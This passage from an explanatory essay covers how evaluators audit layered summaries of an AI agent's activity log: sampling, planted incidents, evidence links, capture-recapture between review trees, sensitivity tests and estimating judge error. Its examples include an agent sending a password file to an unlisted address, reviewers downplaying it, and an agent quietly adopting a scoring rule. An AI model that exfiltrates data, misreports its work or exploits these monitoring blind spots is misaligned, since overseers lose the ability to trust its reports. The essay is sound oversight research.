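because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small. Drug-safety researchers use the same approximation in reverse. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, if none of n patients has a certain side effect, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate extends up to about 3/n. By this rule, 60 sound passages would still be compatible with about 50 misreported ones in the company's log.

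The rule of thumb slightly overestimates the number of passages needed, because an evaluator sampling from a finite log can avoid drawing the same passage twice.

| Share of passages misreported | Passages needed by the 3/q rule | Passages needed in a log of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 | 11 |
| 10% | 30 | 29 |
| 5% | 60 | 57 |
| 1% | 300 | 258 |
| 0.1% (one passage) | 3,000 | 950 |

Random audits work well for finding common faults. If reviewers drop an important expression of doubt from one passage in ten, an evaluator will probably notice within three hours. Random samples can also give good estimates of overall quality. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation of an automatic judge whose error rate varied between kinds of agent run. Correcting the judge with 4,800 existing human labels left an average error of 0.077. Combining its verdicts with human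 labels for a random 12% of the new runs reduced this to about 0.02.

The method fails when the verdict depends on a single passage. The chance of drawing passage 437 equals the share of the log that the evaluator reads, so an audit of 57 passages would include it 5.7% of the time. In most of the other cases, the evaluator would correctly conclude that reviewers rarely misreport anything but still accept the wrong verdict.

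Very small audits provide little evidence even about common faults. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) lists several tasks on which an AI agent did no damage in eight runs, yet the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of damage goes up to 37%. On another task, the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, all eight runs in a sample would be clean about a third of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator recognizes every misreported passage in the sample. Two evaluators who read the same passages separately can estimate how many both have missed. McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, gives the formula that software testers use:

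total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

If one evaluator finds eight misreported passages and another finds seven, with five in common, the estimated total is 8 × 7 / 5, or about 11, of which they have found ten. Evaluators who tend to miss the same things will overlap more, which makes the estimate too low.

### Reading the riskiest passages first

Suppose a program searches the log for file transfers, password files and changed permissions, and flags 50 passages. If such a search would flag a decisive passage 80% of the time, an evaluator who reads all 50 has an 80% chance of seeing it, compared with 5% for 50 passages chosen at random.

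Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, recommend combining random and targeted selection for a different kind of audit. Their auditors would question AI researchers about work that AI systems had done for them, to test whether anyone on the team understood it. If 5% of the work would fail, random selection needs 45 audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure and 90 for a 99% chance. At lower failure rates, Bodkin and colleagues consider it important to look for warning signs, such as little human review. They would still choose some work at random to track trends.

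Sampling by risk assumes that someone knows which signs indicate danger. A passage with none of the listed signs is never selected, and the reviewers may have overlooked it because it lacks them. The 80% is therefore the least reliable number in the example. The company could measure it on past incidents, but new kinds of incident may have different signs.

A sample chosen by risk also misrepresents the log as a whole unless the evaluator gives each passage the right weight. Suppose that the search flags 100 passages. The evaluator reads 40 of these and finds four misreported, then reads 20 of the other 900 and finds one. The raw rate is 5 in 60, or 8.3%. But each flagged passage in the sample stands for 2.5 flagged passages in the log, and each unflagged one stands for 45, so the estimated total is

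4 × 2.5 + 1 × 45 = 55 passages, or 5.5%

Most of this estimate comes from one unflagged passage. If the evaluator had drawn a different passage, the estimate might have been 1%.

### Planting known details

The company can also create incidents of its own. It inserts invented entries into the log, such as a payroll file sent to an unlisted address, and counts how many reach the verdict. If 31 of 50 arrive, the estimated survival rate is 62%, with a margin of error of

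1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50) ≈ 0.13

so the true rate is probably between 49% and 75%. This tells the company how much a clean verdict is worth. If it first put the chance of a real incident at 10%, a clean verdict should lower that to about 4%, assuming that real incidents survive as often as planted ones.

The company can test the 50 seeds one at a time. Each seed affects only four reports, so the company can plant it, have fresh reviewers rewrite those four, and leave the rest of the tree unchanged. For 50 seeds, this means 200 reports and about 14 hours of reading. The seeds can't all go into one run of the tree, because a 100-word verdict has no room for 50 incidents and reviewers who keep finding seeds will start to expect them.

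Counting the seeds at every level shows where they disappear. If 45 appear in the leaf reports, 40 at depth 2, 35 at depth 1 and 31 in the verdict, each level loses about 11% of what it receives. If only 32 appear in the leaf reports, nearly all the losses occur at the leaves.

Seeds have to go through every step of the chain, because a test of one step can miss losses that build up over many. In an experiment in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent collected twelve facts from a long document while repeatedly compressing its notes. When each summary overwrote the last, the agent recalled 33–56% of the facts at the end. With reversible compression, it recalled about 95%. The two methods looked identical in single-turn tests.

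#### Software faults and airport bags

*Software Quality* credits the technique to Harlan Mills, who described it in an IBM report in 1972. One member of a test team plants known faults in a program, and the others look for faults of any kind. If they find the same share of real faults as of planted ones, the total number of real faults is

(planted / planted found) × real faults found

McConnell gives a hypothetical example in which testers find 31 of 50 planted faults and 600 real ones. This implies that the program has about 968 real faults, of which about 368 are still undiscovered. McConnell recommends planting faults of every severity in every part of the program, and warns that teams sometimes forget to remove them. The company would likewise have to keep a list of its seeds, or it might accuse the agent of something that never happened.

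Airports use seeds every day. Their X-ray machines add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags, and record whether the security officer notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport noticed an average of 88% of the added images. Many airports retrain officers whose rate falls below a minimum.

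Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers judge how realistic 600 of these images looked. Based on the officers' ratings, 34% were unrealistic after a correction for the sampling method. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The unrealistic share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% for images with bags.

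Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how well officers detect real threats. If they spotted every unrealistic image, they would have caught (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66, or 82%, of the realistic ones. This correction is fairly small, but it accounts only for the flaws that officers could see. Officers with high hit rates also do better on a separate certification test, so results on the images can at least help identify who is better at the job.

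Planting seeds also changes how alert reviewers are. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and airports add threat images partly to make threats less rare and give officers feedback. Planting seeds all the time might likewise make the company's reviewers more alert, but if the company planted them only during a test that the reviewers knew about, it would probably overestimate their usual alertness.

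#### Seeds that are easier to notice than real cases

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that error seeding assumes planted faults are as hard to detect as real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested this assumption by having 12 language models review code for computer chips. For each of 42 designs, the models judged one version with a real bug, usually left by a model that had written the code, and one with an artificial bug made by changing a single operation. Across 504 reviews of each kind, they missed the real bug 28 times (5.6%) and the artificial one 9 times (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that real bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code that a model wrote to look right, whereas an artificial bug changes one visible symbol.

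A difference of this size would matter a lot over four nodes. If each node loses 11% of the seeds, about 62% of the seeds reach the verdict. If each node loses three times that share of real incidents, only about 19–20% of the incidents reach it.

The bias can also go the other way. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites research in which faults planted by hand made a set of software tests look worse at finding real faults than it was. Carefully selected automatic changes to the code gave a more accurate estimate. The company's safest seeds are probably real incidents from older logs, with the names and dates changed. It could also mix the seeds with unusual entries that weren't planted and ask people to pick them out. If they can do this easily, reviewers probably can too.

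### Links to the evidence

Each claim in a report could cite the number of the passage that supports it. The report on passages 401 to 500 would then read "one minor irregularity (437)", and the reviewer at the root could read the original entry in four minutes. A passage number adds only one word, so it takes up little space even in a 100-word report.

Links make it easier to catch invented and distorted claims, because a checker knows where to look. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict form of linking to failed agent runs. A language model that alleges an error must quote both the faulty step and the instruction or observation it contradicts, or the system discards the allegation. The system stores each step at three levels of detail, so the model can read the current step in full and distant ones in brief. The system correctly identified the step responsible for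 the failure in 34% of runs on average, compared with 31% for the best model that just read the whole run. On coding runs of about 120 steps, the figures were 24% and 17%.

#### A system for long-running agents

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a system that finds decisions an agent made alone and that its user should check. A fixed program first cuts the record of the agent's work into units of evidence, such as a paragraph the agent wrote or a command with its result. Each unit keeps its original text, an identifier and its location. The program then groups units that belong to the same activity, with the demand, the action and the response in order, and groups these activities by task. Finally, a language model reads the arranged evidence, which no model has paraphrased, and names the decisions that need checking, citing the units that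 support its findings.

One of their tests used 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Each session stopped just before the programmer objected to something the agent had done, and the model had to work out which decision most needed the programmer's attention. All eight models tested were more likely to cite a relevant unit when they read the arranged evidence than when they read the original record. The best two did so in 61% of sessions, up from 55%.

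Sun and colleagues also measured false alarms, using 50 sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without.

| Model | Real cases flagged, original record | Real cases flagged, arranged evidence | False alarms, original record | False alarms, arranged evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

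Luna's high detection rate is nearly worthless because Luna flagged almost everything. GLM-5.3 improved most. If 5% of sessions contained a decision worth raising, 6% of its alerts would be right with the original record and 15% with the arranged evidence. That would make it useful for choosing what to read first, but an evaluator could not rely on it alone because it still missed 46% of the real cases.

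The models could cite original units under both conditions, so the experiment shows the value of arranging evidence rather than of links themselves. It also shows that models can fail even when they have the evidence. Sun and colleagues found that in every failure by these three models on the 100 sessions, the model had the relevant evidence in front of it. The same was true of 69–81% of failures in two other tests, which used program code.

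Tracing a confident claim back to its evidence can still overturn it. In one demonstration, a coding agent reported that extra training data had raised a classifier's accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. When the agent worked with the review system, it traced the data and found that 8 of the 80 extra examples came from altered copies of the validation data. It disclosed this and kept the original classifier. Sun and colleagues ran each of their five demonstrations only once with the system and once without it, so these are illustrations rather than measurements.

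#### Keeping identifiers through compression

Links are useful only if each merge preserves them. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to shorten an agent's history without losing links. For each piece of information, the system can keep the exact value, write a summary, leave a pointer to the stored original, or drop the item from view. The original stays in storage in every case. The system chooses by working backward from what the agent still has to do. For example, the agent may need the exact path of a file for its next command but only a pointer to the long report inside. If it's unclear whether a later step needs something, the system keeps the exact value.

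On one set of tasks, agents with this system scored 87.6 and read 24.6% less text than agents that kept their whole history, which scored 72.6. These scores don't measure how well anyone can oversee the agents. The company could use the same rule in its reports by keeping addresses, file names and passage numbers exact and summarizing everything else. But the company's reviewers may not know what the evaluator will need, whereas an agent can tell from its unfinished tasks what it will need next.

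Someone also has to follow the links. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found no consistent benefit from saving an agent's full earlier context in a file before summarizing it, possibly because the agent didn't know when to look there. In the company's tree, if each of the ten reports that reach the root had five links, reading all 50 passages would take about three and a half hours. A reviewer with less time would have to choose a few.

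#### What has no link

Links from a report's claims to its source don't reveal omissions, because an omitted fact has no claim to link from. They also don't help with general statements such as "nothing in the log suggests misuse", because the evidence is the entire log and no single passage can confirm it.

Reports could partly make up for this by listing what they leave out. A reviewer who merges reports on passages 431 to 440 might have to list every passage number and mark the ones the new report doesn't otherwise mention. This would expose a skipped passage but not a skipped sentence. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does something similar for AI research agents. The software shows the directions an agent considered and abandoned, along with the ones it pursued, and links its findings to the decisions behind them. Fourteen researchers said they understood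 the agent's decisions better with the software than with an ordinary chat window, but their impressions don't show how many omissions they caught.

### Asking the source and the report the same questions

An evaluator can look for omissions by writing questions about a passage and answering them twice, once from the passage and once from the report. Different answers show that something changed between the passage and the report.

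| Question | Passage 437 | Report at depth 2 | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a file go to an unlisted address? | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| What was in the file? | Passwords | Not stated | Not stated |
| Does anything suggest misuse? | Yes | Possibly | No |

An answer of "not stated" indicates that the report omits something, and an answer that contradicts the source indicates that the report distorts it. To find claims in the report that have no basis in the source, the evaluator has to write questions about the report instead and try to answer them from the source.

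*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) turns this into a score, the share of the original facts that someone can still answer correctly from the summary. The score depends heavily on which facts the questions cover. A summary might say that the cancer drug erlotinib works against several related enzymes but leave out how strongly it acts on each. An evaluator who asks only whether the drug works will not notice that the measurements are missing. Exact values and exceptions to general rules tend to disappear first, so an evaluator should ask about those.

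If an evaluator had asked readers of Ghafouri and Ferrara's relayed library article only about the cost and the level of public support, the article would have seemed almost intact, even though it no longer mentioned the new jobs or the councilman.

Standard tests of AI agents can hide losses in the same way. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that agents had lost about one of three rules after the first summary of their context and about two after the tenth. Yet for two models that can read a million tokens, scores on long tasks hardly depended on how full the context got before the agent summarized it. The tasks apparently required little of what the summaries left out.

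The evaluator should write the questions from the source before reading the report, because someone who starts from the report is unlikely to ask about something it omits. The evaluator has to read each passage to do this, so the questions cover only the sampled passages. They can also miss facts within those passages. If a passage contains 40 facts and the evaluator asks about ten at random, there is a 25% chance of asking about a given decisive fact. A language model could write questions about all 1,000 passages, but if it has the same expectations as the reviewers, it may not ask about the facts they leave out.

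Whoever answers questions about the source from the report must also use only the report. A language model may correctly guess a missing detail from general knowledge, as GPT-3 did when it restored Voldemort's name, and the evaluator would then count the lost detail as preserved. Asking about names and numbers that nobody could guess reduces this risk.

A different answer is not always a fault, either, because the verdict is so short that it must leave most questions unanswered. The evaluator should count only the questions whose answers could change the verdict, which requires the same judgment about importance that the reviewers had to make. Suh and colleagues similarly argue that asking an agent to explain its work helps people who know what they want to find, but people returning to a long run also need to discover what deserves their attention. In one of their examples, an agent has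 produced 166 reports and quietly adopted a scoring rule that throws out partly correct answers. A researcher who doesn't suspect such a rule has no reason to ask about it.

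## Inferring drift from outputs alone

Some evaluators cannot open the log. For example, the company might refuse to show it to an outside auditor because it contains customers' data. The auditor can still have reviewers repeat their work, give them test material, or compare what different reviewers wrote.

### Round trips

In a round trip, a reviewer or model makes a change and then undoes it, and the auditor compares the result with the starting document. If s is the starting document, f the change and f⁻¹ its inverse, work without errors gives

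f⁻¹(f(s)) = s

Any difference reveals an error, even if nobody knows what the intermediate document should have looked like. DELEGATE-52, the document-editing benchmark described earlier, relies on this, which let Laban and colleagues cover 52 fields without paying experts to write reference answers.

A round-trip score measures errors only if the model attempts the change, because returning the document untouched would earn a perfect score. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits, and it labeled 93.8% of them as full or partial attempts at the task. It labeled 16.7% as partial attempts, which are probably easier to undo, so the benchmark's scores may be slightly too high. The return step must also preserve any errors from the first step. If a model converted a ledger into euros at the wrong rate and then back at the same wrong rate, the round trip would look perfect.

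The auditor never sees how good the intermediate document was, and so can't tell from a low score which step went wrong. A poor edit may also get a high score because it is easy to reverse.

Many tasks, including summarizing, have no inverse. Laban and colleagues got around this for some edits by having the model save the missing information, such as the original order of a document's sections, in a separate file. For a summary, that file would have to contain everything the summary left out, and the round trip would then reveal nothing about the summary. An auditor could still test how carefully reviewers handle reports by having one reviewer sort the contents of ten made-up reports by type of event and another restore the original ten. Comparing the restored reports with the originals would reveal a lost detail, such as an address. But this would not test how reviewers choose what to leave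 out of a merged report, and the company lost the password file through such a choice.

### Deciding whether two documents match

Round trips also need a reliable way to compare two documents. To test whether a general measure would have done as well as their separate scoring program for each field, Laban and colleagues compared eight such measures with their own scores on 9,851 pairs of documents. Some measures counted shared characters or words, and others compared embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. In two, a language model rated how equivalent the documents were on a scale from 0 to 100.

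GPT 5.4 was the best judge. Its rank correlation with the field-specific scores was 0.63, so it captured about 40% of the variance (the correlation squared). But many of these pairs were easy to judge because one document was obviously cut short. On about 4,600 pairs in which the documents were similar in length, the correlation fell to 0.47, or about 22% of the variance. Simple measures of overlap reached about 0.40, or 16%.

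Measures based on shared characters and words gave harmless rewording scores that were too low, while embeddings and model judges gave scores that were too high to documents that looked similar but contained serious errors. Scores that are too high are more dangerous for an auditor, because a report that a file went to a listed address looks very similar to a report that it went to an unlisted one. The field-specific scores are also imperfect, because a program can miss aspects of a document that the program's authors did not think of.

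No such program exists for prose reports about an agent's log. The company could make the reports easier to compare by having reviewers fill in a list with fixed fields, such as the passage number, the file and the address it was sent to.

### Two trees on the same log

Suppose the company has two separate trees review the same log. If their verdicts conflict, at least one is wrong. If each tree also lists the anomalies it found, the overlap between the lists gives an estimate of how many both trees missed. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate the size of a population from how many marked animals they catch again.

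The formula is the one given earlier for two evaluators who audit the same passages. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces the argument for it to a note from the 1970s by the mathematician George Pólya. Let N be the unknown number of anomalies, and let the two trees find each one with probabilities p and q. The first tree then finds about a = pN anomalies and the second about b = qN. If they succeed independently, both find about c = pqN. Therefore

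ab / c ≈ (pN × qN) / (pqN) = N

Suppose one tree finds 12 anomalies, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first tree found 6 of the second tree's 10 anomalies. If it found the same share of all the anomalies, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the trees found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so they probably missed about four.

These numbers are too small for a precise estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the method to links within a computer-checked proof, gives a version that still works when the lists don't overlap:

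(a + 1)(b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1 = 13 × 11 / 7 − 1 ≈ 19.4

The estimate has a standard error of about 3 here, so the true total could easily be 16 or 25. Klazar proved that the percentage error shrinks as the number of errors in the text grows, but the guarantee is loose. With the detection rates in this example, it would take about 100,000 anomalies to guarantee an estimate within 10% of the truth 95% of the time, although the usual approximation suggests that about 260 would be enough.

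#### Blind spots and false alarms

The estimate depends heavily on the two trees being independent. The table shows what happens on average in five cases.

| Case | True total | First tree, second tree, both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trees succeed independently | 20 | 12, 10, 6 | 20 |
| Neither tree can see another ten anomalies | 30 | 12, 10, 6 | 20 |
| Each tree finds 90% of 20 easy anomalies and 10% of 20 hard ones | 40 | 20, 20, 16.4 | 24 |
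| The trees look for different kinds of anomaly | 20 | 12, 10, 4.2 | 29 |
| Each tree also invents three anomalies | 20 | 15, 13, 6 | 33 |

In the second case, shared blind spots leave the lists unchanged, so the auditor still estimates that four anomalies are missing when 14 are. In the third case, the estimate is too low even without a complete blind spot. The trees find the same easy anomalies, which makes them look thorough. The formula gives an estimate of about one missed anomaly, but they missed more than 16.

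The last two cases raise the estimate. In the fourth, there are ten network anomalies and ten file anomalies. The first tree finds 90% of the network anomalies and 30% of the file anomalies, while the second finds 20% and 80%. Reviewers sometimes divide this way. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged largely different paragraphs. Little overlap may therefore mean that a lot is still undiscovered, or just that the reviewers were looking for different things.

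The estimate can be very low in practice. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four language models search the same excerpts from 15,600 annual reports for numerical limits that a company must respect under its loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Two versions of Google's Gemma flagged 22.95% and 24.02% of the filings and disagreed on 5.38%, so both flagged about 20.8%. The formula implies that both missed only 0.33%. For one of the Gemma models and Qwen, a model from another company, it implies 0.43%.

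Gun also had two stronger models read a sample of the filings in full. Based on their findings, all four original models missed a limit in an estimated 3.7% of filings, about ten times the formula's estimate. The stronger models may also share errors, but Gun settled their disagreements by hand and checked some of their other answers.

All 16 shared misses in Gun's main sample came from rules that applied to every model. In five, the program that chose the excerpts left out the relevant clause. In eight, the instructions did not ask for that kind of clause. The other three involved rules about which numbers and quotations counted. A second tree with the same passages and instructions would have the same gaps. For the second tree, the company should therefore cut the log at different points and reword the instructions, as well as use a different model.

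#### Matching the lists

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the method requires knowing how many defects both inspectors found, not just each inspector's total. That number is hard to determine if one tree reports a copied password file and the other reports "one minor irregularity". If the auditor wrongly matched two pairs of anomalies, the overlap in the first example would rise from 6 to 8, and the estimate would fall from 20 to 15.

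Similar totals do not show that the two trees found the same anomalies. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 was given the number of errors to expect in a text, its score for getting the number right rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for finding the right errors stayed at 0.20. Neither tree should therefore be told how many anomalies the auditor expects or how many the other tree found.

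#### Use in software inspection

Software engineers use capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. In an early application, Eick and colleagues studied 13 reviews of software requirements and designs, treating each inspector's list of defects as a capture. They did not know the true number of defects, so they could not tell how accurate their estimates were.

*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) describes the method as a way to decide whether an inspection can stop, but says it needs at least four inspectors to produce suitable estimates. For the company, four trees would require about 308 hours of reading.

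With more than two lists, statisticians can allow for differences between inspectors and between defects. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) gives an example in which six batches of bug reports contained 12 different bugs, seven of which appeared in only one batch. The model predicted a total of 24. If testers keep finding bugs that nobody else has found, there are probably many more. But even these models cannot count defects that no inspector can notice.

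Capture-recapture also estimates only how many anomalies were missed, not what they are. If the log contains one serious incident and both trees miss it, the auditor may learn very little about it from the overlap between their lists of minor anomalies.

### Changing the input

In a sensitivity test, the auditor gives the tree deliberately different logs and checks whether the verdicts differ. A verdict is evidence about an incident only if

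P(verdict | incident) ≠ P(verdict | no incident)

If the two probabilities are equal, the verdict reflects what the reviewers expected rather than what they read. The auditor has to be able to submit logs, but doesn't need to see the company's real log.

Suppose the auditor writes 20 realistic logs, then copies each one and adds a step in which the agent sends a password file to an unlisted address. The tree reports suspicious activity in 8 of the 20 altered logs and 1 of the 20 originals. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time, so the tree probably responds to such incidents, although it misses most of them.

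Including the unaltered logs shows how often the tree raises alarms when there is no planted incident. If the tree reported suspicious activity in 8 altered logs and 8 originals, it would be raising the same number of alarms with or without an incident, but counting only the alarms in altered logs would suggest that 40% of the planted incidents had reached the verdict.

The chain experiments suggest that deep trees might fail this test. In the earlier calculation about a possible incident one night, the conclusion after three handoffs hardly depended on whether the incident had happened. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that relayed texts converged in emotional intensity as well as in certainty, though their chains ran for 100 steps. There seem to be no published sensitivity tests of a deep tree of reviewers, so any prediction about a tree like the company's is still inferred from chains.

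#### Flawed research papers

The closest test in review work is *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025), which started with 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. A language model made 391 flawed versions, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or changing a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion. Human checkers looked at 92 of these and judged that the edits had damaged the reasoning in about 90% of them. Another model made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling, minor typos or a different layout.

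Dycke and Gurevych compared the reviews of each altered paper with the review of the original. They measured how much each review discussed the soundness of the research, how positive its comments were, and what overall score it gave. A flaw should have made the reviews more critical, but no automatic reviewer's response differed significantly between flawed and harmless versions on any of the three measures. To check that the test could detect a good reviewer, they simulated one that pointed out each flaw and gave the paper a lower score. The test detected it, with an average effect of 1.70 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the best real reviewer.

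Yet the reviews did change. When Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of the original papers with reviews of versions with harmless changes, only 27–57% of the statements in each pair appeared in both reviews, depending on the reviewer. An auditor who only checked whether different inputs produced different reports would have concluded that these reviewers were paying attention. A sensitivity test therefore needs harmless changes as a control.

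The reviewers used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and only one reviewer used several agents that discussed the paper. Newer models may do better. The results cover only reasoning errors, which may be harder to spot than a copied password file.

Passing any sensitivity test doesn't show that the tree will react to other changes. A tree that reacts to a copied password file may still ignore 50 small changes to the agent's permissions. The auditor therefore learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. The tree's output may also vary so much between runs on the same log that small effects are hard to detect, so the auditor needs to repeat the runs.

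### Error rates without known answers

Suppose three models each decide, for every night in the log, whether there was an incident, and nobody knows the right answers. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how often each rater is wrong from the raters' answers alone. They applied it to doctors.

A simplified version shows how this is possible. Assume that each rater is equally accurate on nights with and without incidents, and let x = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that x is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect rater. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, raters 1 and 2 agree with probability

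(1 + x₁x₂) / 2

The agreement rates therefore reveal the products x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃, and these give each rater's accuracy:

x₁² = (x₁x₂ × x₁x₃) / x₂x₃

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of nights, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so x₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Then x₁ = 0.8, so rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3. Taking the positive square root assumes that the raters do better than chance.

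Dawid and Skene's full method estimates separate rates of missed incidents and false alarms for each rater. It starts with a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the better raters, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Three raters are just enough, because the frequencies of their possible answer patterns provide seven independent numbers for estimating seven unknowns (two error rates for each rater and the share of nights with incidents). With two raters, there are five unknowns but only three independent numbers.

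#### When raters share errors

The basic method assumes that, for a given true answer, the raters make errors independently. If the three raters in the example are instead all wrong on the same 10% of nights and behave as before on the rest, their true accuracies fall to 81%, 72% and 63%, but they agree more often. The formula's estimates become 90%, 83% and 74%, so two of them rise even though all three raters have become less accurate.

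This problem can be serious, as it was with Gun's filings. When none of the four language models flagged a limit in a filing, a Dawid–Skene model fitted to their answers put the chance that the filing contained one at less than 0.01%. The full readings suggest that the true figure was about 5%, or about 1% if only the plainest kind of limit counts.

Gun explains the failure by treating each model's output as the sum of the truth, an error that all the models share, and an error of its own. Subtracting one model's output from another's gives

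(truth + shared + own₁) − (truth + shared + own₂) = own₁ − own₂

Comparing models' outputs cancels out both the truth and any error the models share, so it can show how much the models' own errors differ but not how far all the models are from the truth. For example, Gun changed one rule so that limits found in attached loan documents also counted. The share of filings each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Gun recommends having someone read a sample of the items on which all the models agree. An auditor who cannot open the log could ask someone with access to do this.

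Consistency within one model is even weaker evidence. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict twice on 98% of 2,160 agent runs, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 49–68% of the time, depending on the task and the agent. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that four judges split into two groups of related models with different biases, so they behaved more like two judges. It concludes that agreement between judges overstates their reliability unless they come from different groups.

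#### A few known answers

Some recent methods avoid the independence assumption by using a small set of items with known answers. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's rates of correct and false alarms from such a set. If the judge raises a correct alarm with probability t and a false one with probability f, and a share r of the reports is faulty, the judge will flag

f + (t − f) × r

of them. For example, if t is 80%, f is 10% and the judge flags 17% of the company's reports, then about (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 10% are faulty. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also sets limits on how inaccurate the judge can be. This helps most when there are few known answers, at the cost of a small bias.

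The company would have to provide the known answers from similar material. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* warns that a judge's error rates depend on what it reads, so rates measured on one agent's work do not generally apply to another's.

#### Logical consistency

Disagreement between judges can prove that one is unreliable, without known answers or an assumption about independence. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, works out which combinations of right and wrong answers could have produced the verdicts. If two judges disagree about 30 of 100 reports, at least one is wrong each time, so together they have made at least 30 errors and one of them has made at least 15. If the company requires every judge to be right 90% of the time, it knows that at least one judge falls short, although not which one.

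This reasoning assumes that each question has one right answer. In MT-Bench, a test in which judges compare pairs of chatbot answers, human experts agree about 80% of the time. By the same reasoning, if two experts disagree on 20% of the comparisons, at least one of them must be wrong on at least 10% of all comparisons.

A weaker version uses only how often each judge gave each answer. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel applies it to 25 MT-Bench comparisons graded by the test's creators and by GPT-4.

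| Grader | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test's creators | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

If there were really eight ties, for example, GPT-4 could have recognized at most three of them. Corrada-Emmanuel checks every possible set of true totals and reports that the two graders cannot both be right more than 46% of the time on all three answers. But the totals alone do not support a limit that low. If the true totals were 6, 15 and 4, both graders could be right at least two-thirds of the time on each answer. These totals do not allow both graders to do better than that on all three, so an alarm would be justified only if the auditor required accuracy above two-thirds.

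Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that logical consistency cannot reveal an error on which all the judges agree. If every judge accepted "one minor irregularity" as a fair account of passage 437, their verdicts would be consistent and would not trigger an alarm.
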